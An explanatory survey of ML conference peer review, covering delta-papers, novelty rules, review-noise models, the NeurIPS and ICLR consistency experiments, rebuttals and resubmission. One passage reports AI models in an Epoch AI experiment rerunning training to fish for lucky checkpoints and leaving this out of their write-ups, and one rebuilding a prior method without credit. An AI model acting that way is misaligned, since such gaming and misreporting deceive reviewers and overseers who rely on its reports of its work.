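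Safe work becomes the better choice for authors once the share of quick reviews exceeds −α/β, and quick reviews become the better choice for reviewers once the share of authors who play safe exceeds −γ/κ. With the invented values α = −0.2, β = 0.5, γ = −0.3 and κ = 0.5, these thresholds are 40% and 60%. If both are exceeded, safe work and quick reviewing reinforce each other until almost everyone has adopted them. If neither is exceeded, exploration and careful reviewing take over. If only one is exceeded, the outcome depends on the starting point and on which group adapts faster.

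The model implies that a weak reform can fail where a strong but temporary one would succeed, because only the strong one pushes the community back across the boundary. It also implies that recruiting more reviewers could help, since safe papers would then add less to each reviewer's load. Liu and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration and did not estimate them for any conference. They show that overload could trap a field in safe work, but nobody has yet measured whether it has.

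### Crowding out and accumulation

The main argument against delta-papers is that they take up time and attention that better work could use. Medicine has a well-measured example of papers that add almost nothing, based on the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), a large public dataset about Americans' health. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) describes large numbers of NHANES papers that each link a single factor to a single health condition. This approach ignores how factors interact and doesn't correct for the number of links tested. At a 5% significance threshold, one in 20 factors with no effect will appear to have one.

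*Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* identifies 411 NHANES papers that studied the same combination of factor and outcome as at least one other paper. Three combinations had six papers each. Three of the redundant papers appeared in 2021, 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024. From 2022 to 2024, the total number of papers using NHANES roughly doubled, from 2,535 to 5,182, so the redundant share rose from about 0.5% to 4%.

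These papers hardly count as replications, because a second analysis of the same survey shares any peculiarities of its sample, whereas a study of new participants can reveal that an earlier finding was a fluke. The 411 papers appeared in 112 journals, so many editors would have seen only one of a set. Still, 4% is a small share of the literature. These papers repeat a question exactly. Ordinary delta-papers, which change something minor, are probably much more common but also much harder to count.

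The argument for small contributions is that much of science advances through them. According to Lipton and Steinhardt, progress in machine learning often comes from preparing data better, tuning settings or applying a known method to a new task. They suggest that the language modelling community might have learned more from the details of the tuning than from the supposedly new designs. A paper that openly reported tuning the old model properly would have been more useful, though it would have looked less original.

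Dittrich blames the novelty requirement for many narrow papers. Once somebody has published a general solution to a problem, other researchers cannot easily publish a second one, so they look for a special case that the first paper left out, and the field fills with niche papers. Dittrich would let researchers publish the parts of a paper separately: the introduction, the problem, the main idea, the details and the performance tests. Several teams could publish different details for the same idea, and reviewers could not reject a team's details because another team had already considered the problem. A problem or main idea would still have to be new to be published.

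The proposal would also make it normal for one team to test another's method. Dittrich points out that when inventors test their own methods, the published results nearly always favor the new method. The difficulty is that one paper could become five submissions. Dittrich expects short pieces to take less time to review and would spread them over the whole year, but each would still need suitable reviewers, who are now scarce.

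### Rules that relax the novelty test

Some venues have stopped asking whether a paper is novel enough. *PLOS ONE* judges papers only on validity, apart from requiring clear writing and compliance with its data policy, according to *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (2018). *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal without deadlines, asks whether convincing evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested in the findings, but it doesn't require the method to be new.

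Under TMLR's rules, the web-page paper would fail as written, because three runs do not support the claim that the new component helps. The authors could do more runs or claim only that they found no clear difference. Either version would be more informative than the original. The reviewer would still have to check the evidence, but would not have to argue about whether 0.4 points is enough.

The disadvantage is that readers get less help deciding what deserves their attention. A conference can provide that help separately. For example, the NeurIPS (2026) Journal Track features 88 papers that journals had already accepted, 64 of them from TMLR. The journals' reviewers have checked the evidence, and the conference gives the work an audience.

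NeurIPS still judges papers submitted to the conference itself on originality, but it has changed what originality means for different kinds of work. In 2026, authors had to choose one of five contribution types. NeurIPS (2026) explained the choice with examples of well-known papers.

| Contribution type | Main contribution | What makes it original | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Most papers | New insights, problems, methods or combinations of methods | *Segment Anything*, a model that outlines objects in images |
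| Theory | Analysis and proofs | A new proof technique, tools from another field, or a new way to define a problem | The neural tangent kernel, which links neural networks to an older family of methods |
| Use-inspired | An approach to a real-world need | Known methods combined or reframed to suit that need | Estimating the height of forest canopies |
| Concept and feasibility | An idea too broad to validate in one paper | A highly novel idea | Capsule networks, a new type of neural network |
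| Negative results | Understanding why something does not hold or work | A surprising finding that contradicts a popular belief | A 2016 paper that challenged standard explanations of why neural networks work on new data |

Under the general guidelines, a paper can be original without introducing a new method. It can evaluate existing methods in a revealing way, or make them faster or fairer. The canopy paper is an example from the use-inspired category. Its core models were not new, but the authors analysed what was special about the data and adapted the training to it. The web-page team could make a similar case if it explained why the component helps a particular group of users, but a gain of 0.4 points alone would still be weak.

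The standard is higher for negative results and for broad concepts. This keeps out trivial failures, but a competent experiment that fails unsurprisingly will probably stay unpublished. Another team may then waste time repeating it. NeurIPS also left the review form unchanged, so reviewers still mark every paper for originality and can ignore the guidance. Comparing the marks and acceptance rates of similar papers across types would show whether the types have changed reviewers' behaviour.

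### Small advances made by AI

Reviewers now also see many small advances produced with the help of AI. Raffel reports that a coding agent, given a few papers and a generic outline of the research process, can produce a plausible workshop submission in a few hours of computing. The ICLR chairs complain that current systems are poor at choosing research questions, even when their results are correct. They refer to a post about "theoryslop" and "slopterpretability" by the chairs of COLM, a conference on language models. These are mocking names for low-quality AI-made papers on theory and on interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

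*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested this kind of taste in six AI models. Each model received seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small follow-up experiments. Other AI agents tried to run every experiment, and three AI models judged the results. Of 415 experiments, the judges considered 194 sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. 5% of the completed experiments opened a new direction, while 44% of all proposals matched an obvious follow-up that a model could list after reading the paper.

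Kanke chose papers that were only weeks or months old, so most of the obvious follow-ups counted as new because nobody had published them yet. A reviewer who searched the literature for an earlier version would find nothing. For one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same experiment. If many researchers use the same few models, they could submit near-identical papers without copying one another.

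Kanke did not ask human researchers to propose experiments for comparison, and most human papers also build on recent work in fairly obvious ways. The judges were also AI models, so their view of what is valuable may differ from an expert's. Judging novelty from a proposal also requires care. Kanke cites studies by Si and colleagues in which experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones, but the advantage disappeared once researchers carried out the ideas.

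A harder test is whether AI can match a substantial human advance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model further after its initial training. The benchmark was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen SDPO.

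Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous measure, but its method made training much slower. The figure was 15% at equal training time and without the gain from repeated runs. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models had rerun nearly identical training to benefit from random variation, which is like testing ten useless components and reporting the best. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

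The write-ups also barely mentioned the existing methods the models had built on, so a reviewer would have had trouble identifying the closest prior work and judging the size of the gain. Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better but still fell short. GPT-6 Astra produced the best result, which partly rebuilt SDPO without mentioning it.

This was one task with a demanding target, and most human papers would not match SDPO either. The write-ups also concealed a lot, which is more troubling for peer review. Liu and colleagues cite an audit of AI-made research in which checkers judged 54% of cases correctly when they saw only the manuscript, and 82% when they had access to records of how the system had done the work. Conferences could ask authors for a log of every run, which would expose selective reporting by both people and machines.

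AI can also make major advances. In 2026 it solved major open problems in mathematics, and mathematicians verified and praised an OpenAI model's counterexample to a long-standing conjecture of Paul Erdős. Such results avoid most of the difficulties of judging delta-papers. Mathematicians had already agreed that the question mattered, an answer to an open question is new by definition, and a proof's correctness does not vary between runs. In machine learning, the author usually has to choose the question, the nearest earlier paper may be one of tens of thousands from the same year, and the gain may be noise.

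## How much chance there is in an acceptance

Chance affects the reviews as well as the experiments. Reviewers differ in knowledge and taste, so a paper near the cutoff may be accepted with one set of reviewers and rejected with another. NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees to find out how often this happens.

### Two committees judging the same papers

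The 2014 NeurIPS program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, ran the first experiment and revisited it seven years later in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. They chose 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random, divided the reviewers randomly into two groups, and split the area chairs by hand so that each group had the necessary expertise. Both committees finished reviewing 166 of the papers. Authors responded to each set of reviews separately, and the conference accepted a paper if either committee did.

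The 2021 chairs repeated the test on a larger scale and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). They recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for each chosen paper and split the reviewers at random between two copies, without telling them about the experiment. When the first reviews came out, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under consideration.

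The results need a baseline, because two committees that picked papers at random would still agree on many of them. If each committee accepts a share a of the papers at random, then

share of papers with conflicting decisions = 2a(1 − a)

share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejects = 1 − a

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers sent to both committees | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by each committee | 43 and 44 | 206 and 195 |
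| Accepted by both | 22 | 99 |
| Conflicting decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Conflicting decisions if picked at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| The same if picked at random | 75% | 77.3% |

The random figures use an acceptance rate of 22.7% for 2021 and a rounded 25% for 2014.

The committees agreed on about three-quarters of the papers, mostly because both rejected the same ones. They agreed much less about which papers to accept. Both times, each committee accepted about half of the papers that the other accepted, well above the 23% to 25% expected from random picks.

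Some of these conflicts were mild. In 2021 the chairs showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews and received comments on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. In 48% of the answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In another 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee, and in 7% they thought the other one was right. Sometimes one committee found a wrong proof or a close earlier paper that the other missed. In 24 cases, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions.

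The two committees agreed least about the top papers. One chose 29 of the duplicated papers for talks or spotlights and the other chose 25, but only three papers were chosen by both. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculated that accepting fewer papers would make NeurIPS decisions more arbitrary, while accepting more would hardly change how arbitrary they were. This weakens the case for treating a very low acceptance rate as a sign of quality.

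They found no evidence that review had become noisier since 2014, although submissions had grown more than fivefold. The 2014 sample was so small that the true rerun overlap could have been anywhere from 38% to 64%, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate change. In 2021, some authors put more effort into answering the reviews of the copy with better scores, which may have made the two committees disagree more often. For 50 papers, the authors replied only on that copy. NeurIPS accepted two of those papers, so they can explain few of the 203 conflicts.

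### A model of review noise

The standard model treats each reviewer's impression of a paper, called a reading, as the paper's quality plus an independent error:

x = q + e

Quality q has variance 1 across papers, and the error e has variance v. This v is the review noise, which measures how much reviews of the same paper differ relative to how much papers differ from one another. Quality here means the judgement a paper's reviewers share, since nobody can observe its true merit.

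Two readings of the same paper have only q in common, so their covariance is 1. Each has a total variance of 1 + v. Dividing the first by the second gives their correlation. Averaging n reviews divides the error variance by n, so

correlation between two readings = 1 ÷ (1 + v)

correlation between two averages of n readings = 1 ÷ (1 + v/n)

For ICLR 2027, Arbuzov and colleagues estimate v at 4.21. At that value, the correlation between two individual readings is 1 ÷ 5.21 = 0.19, and the correlation between two averages of three readings is 1 ÷ 2.40 = 0.42. Each additional reviewer helps less. Averaging four readings would raise the correlation to 0.49, but reaching 0.9 would take 38 reviews per paper.

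At NeurIPS 2014, the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55, which corresponds to a v of 2.45 with three reviews per paper. In their proposal for redesigning peer review, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference with that much noise. Its rerun overlap was 50.5%, very close to the overlap in both NeurIPS experiments, although they had not used the overlap to set the noise. The simulated conference accepted 98% of the papers in the top 0.5% by quality, 74% of those between the top 3% and the top 10%, and 51% of those between the top 10% and the top 25%. It also accepted 5% of papers from the bottom half, and these accepted papers made up about a tenth of the program.

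Cortes and Lawrence had estimated noise differently, from the differences between scores within each committee. After correcting for reviewers who were generally generous or harsh, they attributed half of the remaining variation to quality and half to personal opinion, which makes v about 1. This predicts a correlation of 0.50 between two single reviews, which they considered consistent with the observed 0.55. But the observed correlation was between averages of three reviews, which should have correlated 0.75, about three standard errors higher. One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee had discussed the papers, so they agreed with one another more than with reviewers on the other committee.

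### ICLR from 2023 to 2027

Arbuzov and colleagues avoided this problem by studying ratings from before most of the discussion. For ICLR 2023, 2024 and 2025, they used ratings recorded when the reviews came out or within days. For 2026, they used the scores that ICLR restored to their earlier values after reviewers' identities leaked, and for 2027, the public ratings on 6 November 2026.

A reviewer has to convert an exact impression into one of a few levels on the form. The fit therefore estimates v and the cutoffs between levels together, as the values that make the observed combinations of ratings most likely. It doesn't need reviewers' names. To check whether the result depended on the number of levels, Arbuzov and colleagues merged the six levels of 2023 to 2025 into four, three and two. The estimates of v changed by about 0.18 at most.

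They then simulated a conference for each year using that year's noise, rating scale and number of reviews per paper. Each simulated conference accepted the 32% of papers with the highest average ratings and broke ties at random.

| ICLR | Reviews per paper | Rating levels | Noise v (95% interval) | Correlation of two readings | Rerun overlap | Top-tenth papers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
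| 2023 | 3.75 | 6 | 2.73 (2.52–2.99) | 0.27 | 56% | 13% |
| 2024 | 3.86 | 6 | 3.31 (3.02–3.62) | 0.23 | 54% | 15% |
| 2025 | 4.05 | 6 | 3.58 (3.37–3.84) | 0.22 | 54% | 16% |
| 2026 | 3.90 | 6 | 3.91 (3.72–4.15) | 0.20 | 52% | 17% |
| 2027 | 3.09 | 4 | 4.21 (4.00–4.40) | 0.19 | 47% | 25% |

A top-tenth paper is one that would rank in the best 10% if the conference averaged a very large number of independent reviews. The simulated conference rejected one in eight of these papers with the 2023 settings and one in four with the 2027 settings. In the 2027 simulation, 22% of accepted papers came from the bottom half by quality. The ratings were still informative, since the typical accepted paper was better than 75% of submissions, while the typical rejected paper was better than only 38%.

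Nobody can count how many top-tenth papers ICLR really rejected. The simulation also uses only first-round averages, while ICLR's area chairs decide after the rebuttal and can read the full reviews. Still, if ICLR had accepted the papers with the best first-round averages in 2025, it would have chosen 75% of the papers that it actually accepted.

The noise rose because ratings differed less from paper to paper, not because reviewers disagreed more. From 2023 to 2025, with the rating scale and review form unchanged, the variance among ratings of the same paper fell by about a tenth, from 2.27 to 2.05 squared rating points. The variance between papers fell by about a third, from 0.73 to 0.49, so disagreement among reviewers had more effect on the ranking.

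The change came from the top of the scale. The share of 8s, which meant a clear accept, fell from 12.0% to 7.8%. The share of 5s, just below the acceptance threshold, rose from 32.3% to 35.6%, while the share of the lowest ratings stayed near a third. The share of papers averaging 6 or higher fell from 21% in 2023 to 13% in 2025. Reviewers who said they were confident also gave fewer high ratings, and the noise in their ratings rose from 2.7 to 3.9.

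Perhaps most of the additional submissions were middling, so excellent papers became a smaller share. Or perhaps reviewers became reluctant to give an 8 to anything. The number of papers averaging 6 or higher grew from about 1,000 to 1,520, which fits the first explanation but doesn't exclude the second. A conference could distinguish the two explanations by mixing some papers from 2023 into a later round and checking whether the new reviewers scored those papers lower.

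### Fewer reviews and a coarser scale in 2027

The sharpest deterioration in the table, between 2026 and 2027, has little to do with noise. ICLR replaced its six rating levels with four that year, and papers had fewer reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues started from the simulated 2026 conference and introduced the changes separately.

| Simulated conference | Accepted papers that are in the top 32% by quality | Top-tenth papers rejected |
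|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 63.8% | 17.3% |
| 2026, with 2027's noise | 63.1% | 18.5% |
| 2026, with 2027's noise and number of reviews | 60.0% | 22.5% |
| 2026, with 2027's noise and four levels | 60.9% | 21.4% |
| 2027, with all three changes | 58.4% | 25.3% |

The rejection rate for papers in the top tenth rose by eight percentage points. The additional noise accounts for only 1.2 of those points, while fewer reviews and the coarser scale account for the rest in roughly equal parts. A conference has more control over the number of reviews and the scale than over the quality of submissions.

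The coarse scale is harmful because it produces ties. With three reviews on a scale from 1 to 4, a paper rated 2, 2 and 3 averages 2.33. In the simulation, 21% of papers had exactly that average and 17% had a higher one. To accept 32% of papers, the conference had to take all of the higher group and about seven in ten of the tied papers, which the simulation chose at random. Even if reviewers had made no errors, ties would have caused almost a quarter of the best papers to be rejected.

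The simulation breaks ties at random, but ICLR's area chairs can read the reviews of tied papers and prefer the one with the stronger arguments, so the simulation probably overstates the damage from the scale. The estimated damage from fewer reviews is also provisional, because ICLR asked area chairs to obtain three reviews per paper and some may have added more after 6 November. The noise estimate could be too low. In the 2023 data, v fell from 2.73 to 2.22 within 15 days as reviewers revised their scores. If some 2027 reviewers had already revised theirs by 6 November, the true first-round noise was higher than 4.21. The main 2027 data also exclude papers already withdrawn, and including those with ratings lowers v slightly, to 4.14.

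ICLR had tried a four-level scoring scale once before, in 2020. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, found that 24% of papers that year received the same score from all their reviewers, compared with 5% to 13% in other years. With only four levels, a reviewer who slightly prefers one paper to another often has to give both the same score, so the matching scores don't necessarily show better agreement. When Huang converted the ten-point scores from 2021 into the four levels of 2020, the estimate of how much the reviewers had in common lost about two-fifths of its precision, but its value did not clearly change.

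Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020) simulated ICLR decisions in *An Open Review of OpenReview* and found that the chance that an accepted paper would be accepted again fell from 75% in 2017 to 66% in 2020. In their simulation, using five reviewers instead of two raised the 2020 figure by only three points, and no number of reviewers could raise it above 75%, because area chairs differ in how high a score they require.

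### What rebuttal changes

Authors usually see the rebuttal as a chance to make up for being assigned unfavorable reviewers. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal et al., 2025) compares scores before and after the rebuttal. Reviewers left 81% of scores unchanged in 2024 and 75% in 2025. They raised 17% and 23% in those years, and lowered about 1%. Since nearly all changes were upward, a paper had to gain more than its rivals to move up. Nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% before the rebuttal were no longer in that group afterwards.

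Rebuttals had less effect at ACL 2018. Reviewers changed 13% of scores, which probably affected the acceptance of 6.6% of papers, according to figures cited in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023). In *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019), Gao, Eger and colleagues found that authors' replies at the same conference had a small effect, mostly on borderline papers. A reviewer's final score depended mainly on the first score and how far it was from the other reviewers' scores, which they call a conformity bias.

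Reviewers at ICLR also move towards the other reviewers' ratings, but mostly by raising low ratings. In 2025, according to Arbuzov and colleagues, reviewers raised half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below the average of the paper's other reviews, but lowered only one in twenty of those at least 2.5 points above it. When a paper had one review well below the rest, as many did, ICLR accepted it 53% of the time if that reviewer raised the rating and 19% of the time otherwise. The higher rating didn't necessarily cause the acceptance, because a reviewer may also raise a score after seeing that the paper is going to be accepted.

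Reviewers agreed much more by the end of the review process. Among papers that reached a decision in 2025, the correlation between two ratings of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. If the reviewers had learned things about the papers that any other committee would also have learned, the formula for averages implies that the correlation between the average ratings of two four-person committees would rise from 0.41 to 0.66. Of these conferences, only NeurIPS 2021 allowed a check, and there the correlation between the two committees barely changed, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after. However, that was a different conference four years earlier, and some authors put uneven effort into their replies to the two committees, which may have hidden a real improvement.

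Arbuzov and colleagues also simulated reviewers moving towards one another without learning anything. They changed each first-round rating by an amount drawn from real changes to similar ratings, regardless of the paper's quality. Agreement rose from 0.15 to 0.26, about three-fifths of the real increase, but the share of accepted papers that were in the top 32% by quality fell from 61.3% to 57.7%.

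The simulation shows that agreement can rise while selection gets worse, but not that this happened at ICLR. A good rebuttal can clear up a misunderstanding or supply a missing experiment. An honest reviewer who learns something from it will usually raise the score, since authors argue only in favour of their papers. A study by Louis and colleagues, which Arbuzov and colleagues cite, found that reviewers raised 27% of ratings when authors had replied and 2.7% when they had not, but authors may have replied more often when they thought they had a chance.

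### No clear trend in final scores

Huang found no continuing increase in the role of chance. Using a similar model, Huang analysed 134,912 reviews of 36,113 ICLR papers from 2017 to 2025 and estimated the share of the variation in scores that comes from the paper rather than the reviewer. This share equals 1 ÷ (1 + v), the correlation between two readings. It was 0.58 in 2017 and then stayed between 0.38 and 0.48, with no significant trend. The fall that Tran and colleagues saw from 2017 to 2020 did not continue, and it depended heavily on the unusually high share in 2017.

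The two studies are consistent, because Huang used scores from after the discussion. Huang's results correspond to a v of 1.30, 1.44 and 1.34 for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted their own model to final scores and got 1.31, 1.42 and 1.34. Final scores show no trend in either study, but with first-round scores, v rises from 2.73 to 3.31 and then 3.58 over the same years.

Huang estimated that a new set of reviewers would reverse between a fifth and a quarter of ICLR's decisions. For simulated two-reviewer committees, the share of decisions reversed rose by 0.62 percentage points a year from 2017 to 2025. That figure leaves out withdrawn papers, which had become more numerous. Most had low scores, so any two committees would have agreed to reject them, and leaving them out made the remaining papers look harder to judge. With withdrawn papers included, the rise was about a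 third as large, at 0.21 points a year, and no longer significant.

Finding no trend in nine yearly figures is weak evidence that nothing changed. Huang's test could reliably detect a change in the paper's share of the variation only if it was at least 0.022 a year. In first-round scores, that share fell from 0.27 to 0.19 over four years, or 0.02 a year. The test might well have missed an equally fast decline in final scores.

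Final scores also make decisions look more reliable than they are. Huang checked the method against NeurIPS 2021, where the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that authors had not withdrawn. With four reviewers per paper, the simulation predicted 21.9%. Huang had treated the agreement reached in discussion as knowledge about the paper and assumed that area chairs given the same scores always make the same decision. When Huang let the area chairs' decisions vary, the prediction rose to 25.7%, so their inconsistency could account for most of the gap.

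The first-round scores are better evidence of how much independent reviewers agree, but acceptance also depends on what happens after the first round. ICLR could measure how much its decisions depend on chance by sending a sample of papers through two complete committees, as NeurIPS did. Neither NeurIPS experiment covers the years since 2021, when submissions grew fastest.

### Agreement and merit

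All of these figures measure consistency. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that both accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and both be wrong. The noise model counts any preference that all reviewers share as quality, even a prejudice. Tran and colleagues found a possible example at ICLR 2020, where area chairs were more likely to accept papers from the ten highest-ranked universities than other papers with the same review scores. The advantage was worth about 0.15 points in the average score.

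Citations offer a rough check on review scores that doesn't depend on the reviewers. Seven years after NeurIPS 2014, the scores of its 414 accepted papers had almost no correlation with their citation counts (0.05). Tran and colleagues found weak correlations at ICLR 2020, 0.17 among accepted posters and 0.22 among rejected and withdrawn papers. Accepted papers all scored fairly well, and a narrow range of scores makes any correlation look smaller. Citations also depend on a paper's topic and its authors' fame. Still, if scores were a good guide to influence, the correlation among accepted papers should have been stronger. Cortes and Lawrence did find a stronger relationship among papers that NeurIPS had rejected, and concluded that its reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

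Even people who know the work well rank it differently. When the 2021 NeurIPS chairs asked authors with several submissions to rank them by scientific contribution, co-authors disagreed about the order of their shared papers roughly a third of the time. Some of the variation counted as noise in the model is therefore reasonable disagreement about what matters, and better training or more careful reading would not remove it.

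A single value of v also hides differences between fields. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, sorted 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR from 2021 to 2026 into 219 topics. Among papers with the same score, the chance of acceptance varied by topic, and in the most extreme comparison one group's chance was eight times the other's. The gap could be unfair, or area chairs could be correcting for generous reviewers in some topics. Either way, an author's odds may be quite different from the conference average.

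Cortes and Lawrence warn against trying to remove all inconsistency from reviewing. They argue that if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it may be better for the mistakes to vary, because a perfectly uniform process could reject one kind of paper every time. An author who was unlucky can submit the paper to another conference and hope for different reviewers.

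## Rejected papers that come back

Resubmitting a paper to another conference takes an author little effort, but it requires another set of reviews. The new reviewers start from the beginning, usually without knowing that others have already reviewed the paper. Authors who receive poor reviews often withdraw before the decision, which lets them submit the paper elsewhere sooner, since conferences turn away papers that are still under review at another one.

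### How many rounds a paper takes

Suppose a paper has the same chance of acceptance, a, every time, and that after a rejection or withdrawal its authors resubmit it with probability r. It then goes from one round to the next with probability r(1 − a). It reaches the third round with the square of that probability, the fourth with the cube, and so on. The sum is

expected rounds per paper = 1 ÷ (1 − r(1 − a))

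If conferences accept 25% of submissions and 80% of rejected papers are resubmitted, a paper goes through 2.5 rounds of review on average, or 7.5 reviews at three per round. If the number of new papers stays steady, 60% of all submissions are then resubmissions. If the acceptance rate falls to 20%, the average rises to about 2.8 rounds and 8.3 reviews, so reviewers do 11% more work for the same amount of research.

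The main simplification is that the chances stay constant. Authors may improve a paper after each set of reviews or become less likely to resubmit after several rejections, and either would reduce the number of rounds. Papers also differ in quality. If half had a 40% chance of acceptance and half had a 10% chance, the average for new papers would still be 25%, but papers would go through 2.7 rounds on average. Reviewers would spend almost two-thirds of their effort on the weaker half, because those papers come back more often. With a at 0.25, lowering r from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces the average from 2.5 rounds to 1.8.

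### Which papers leave ICLR

ICLR's public records show how many papers authors withdraw. Arbuzov and colleagues found that authors withdrew 20.9% of reviewed papers in 2023, 21.5% in 2024 and 25.2% in 2025. For 2026, ICLR reports 5,042 withdrawals, or 25.8% of valid submissions, a slightly different base from reviewed papers.

Most withdrawn papers had little chance of acceptance. In 2025, authors withdrew 56% of the ICLR papers in the lowest tenth by first-round score, compared with 0.5% in the highest tenth. ICLR accepted only 0.3% of the lowest tenth. In 2023, about two-thirds of withdrawals came within 15 days of the reviews' release.

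Because reviews are noisy, authors also withdraw some good papers. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that about 256 of the papers withdrawn in 2025, or 9%, would have ranked in the top quarter if many independent reviewers had judged them. This assumes that authors decided whether to withdraw based only on their average score. If authors with good papers were more confident and so less likely to withdraw, the true number was lower.

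It is hard to find out where rejected papers go next. Mogul and Anderson listed this among the field's unanswered questions in 2008, and Arbuzov and colleagues still call for records of where authors send withdrawn and rejected papers. ICLR's public archive would let researchers match its rejected papers with later publications. But NeurIPS keeps a rejected paper private unless its authors choose to make it public, so researchers may lose track of a paper that both conferences reject. The ICLR chairs mention junior researchers who are resubmitting a backlog of good papers after poor reviews, but do not say how common this is.

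The value r = 0.8 is therefore only an illustration. ICLR 2026 rejected 8,408 papers, and authors withdrew another 5,042. If authors sent 80% of these 13,450 papers to another conference, reviewers there would have to write about 32,000 reviews, at three per paper.

### When authors choose whether to try again

The formula treats r as fixed, but authors decide whether to resubmit, and a conference's rules affect their decision. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models this decision as a game. A prestigious conference first announces how good a paper's reviews must be for it to be accepted. In each round, the author either submits there or takes a safe option, such as arXiv or a venue that accepts everything. Acceptance at the conference is worth V, and the safe option is worth 1. Each round of delay multiplies these values by η, a number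 below 1 that is higher for more patient authors.

Zhang and colleagues judge the conference by two measures. Conference quality is the total quality of the papers it accepts, where papers it would be better off without count as negative. Review burden is the expected number of reviews a paper uses over all its rounds.

In the simplest version, authors know exactly how good their papers are. A rejection teaches them nothing, so anyone who finds it worthwhile to submit once will keep submitting until the paper gets in. If P is the chance of acceptance in each round, this plan is worth

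VP ÷ (1 − η(1 − P))

The author submits if the result is greater than 1, the value of the safe option. Rearranging gives

P > (1 − η) ÷ (V − η)

Zhang and colleagues set V to 5 and η to 0.7 in many of their examples. With these values, the author submits any paper that has more than a 7% chance of acceptance in each round. A paper just above that threshold needs about 14 rounds on average to be accepted.

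The conference accepts weaker papers than its bar suggests, because a paper below the bar gets in as soon as one set of reviewers overrates it. Zhang and colleagues call the difference the resubmission gap. With the same values, one review per paper and normally distributed errors, the conference has to set its bar about 1.5 standard deviations of reviewer error above the quality it wants.

Every submitted paper eventually gets in, even though the conference may reject most of them in any one round. Accepting them all the first time might not save work, because the conference would have to lower its bar. That would attract weaker papers, whose authors would then go through the same cycle of rejection and resubmission.

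A lower acceptance rate always means more reviewing in the rounds formula, but in this model a higher bar also deters some authors from submitting, so the burden can rise or fall. The direction depends mainly on how many papers are just good enough to be worth submitting, since these need the most rounds. The trade-off between quality and burden always worsens when the conference is more prestigious or authors are more patient, because authors then find it worthwhile to keep submitting less promising papers.

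Zhang and colleagues found that making reviews more accurate helps more than adding reviews. In one example, half of all papers are good and each submission gets three reviews a round. Raising reviewers' chance of judging a paper correctly from 60% to 70% cuts the burden from almost 6.7 reviews per paper to 3.4. Using more than three reviews a round was rarely worth it.

Real authors are unsure about their own work, so Zhang and colleagues also simulated authors who learn from each set of reviews and may give up. The researchers based the simulated spread of paper quality and review scores on data from ICLR 2020 and 2021. With the 2020 data, the conference could still reach at least 94% of the best possible quality when authors judged their own papers no better than a reviewer would. This took up to 1.8 times as many reviews as when authors knew their papers' quality exactly.

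Zhang and colleagues took only the scores from data. They chose the values of V and η themselves, and did not test whether authors weigh their chances as the model assumes. They also assume that a paper's quality never changes, although authors often improve a paper between submissions, and that there is a single prestigious conference, or several that act as one. ICLR's withdrawals show that authors respond to low scores, but not whether those authors gave up, as discouraged authors do in the model, or resubmitted at the next deadline.

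### When overload attracts more submissions

Zhang and colleagues also assume that reviewers stay equally accurate however many papers arrive. Bergstrom and Gross (2026) drop that assumption in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*. They write about journals, but conference authors face similar incentives.

In their basic model, an elite journal has room for a fixed share of the field's papers, and another journal publishes everything else. Authors know roughly how good their papers are. Submitting to the elite journal costs c, which includes the delay, and publication there brings a reward v. An author submits there if the chance of acceptance is higher than c/v. The journal then fills its space with the papers that get the best reviews.

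When reviews are accurate, researchers with weak papers expect rejection and mostly don't submit. Bergstrom and Gross call this screening. Noisier reviews improve a weak paper's chances, so more researchers submit. In one of their examples, the journal has room for 20% of papers, the reward v is five times c, and the errors of both authors and reviewers vary as much as quality itself. Solving the equations for this case shows that about 55% of authors submit. If the standard deviation of reviewers' errors doubles, about 66% submit. If the reward doubles instead, about 74% do.

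The feedback arises if the additional papers make reviews even noisier by forcing editors to give their best reviewers more work or invite less accurate ones. The noisier reviews then attract more weak papers. This magnifies the effect of any increase in the rewards for publishing and makes the effects of a temporary surge last longer. Bergstrom and Gross speak of a "meltdown", but submissions in their examples settle at a higher level instead of growing without limit, and they expect submissions to return to normal eventually after a temporary surge.

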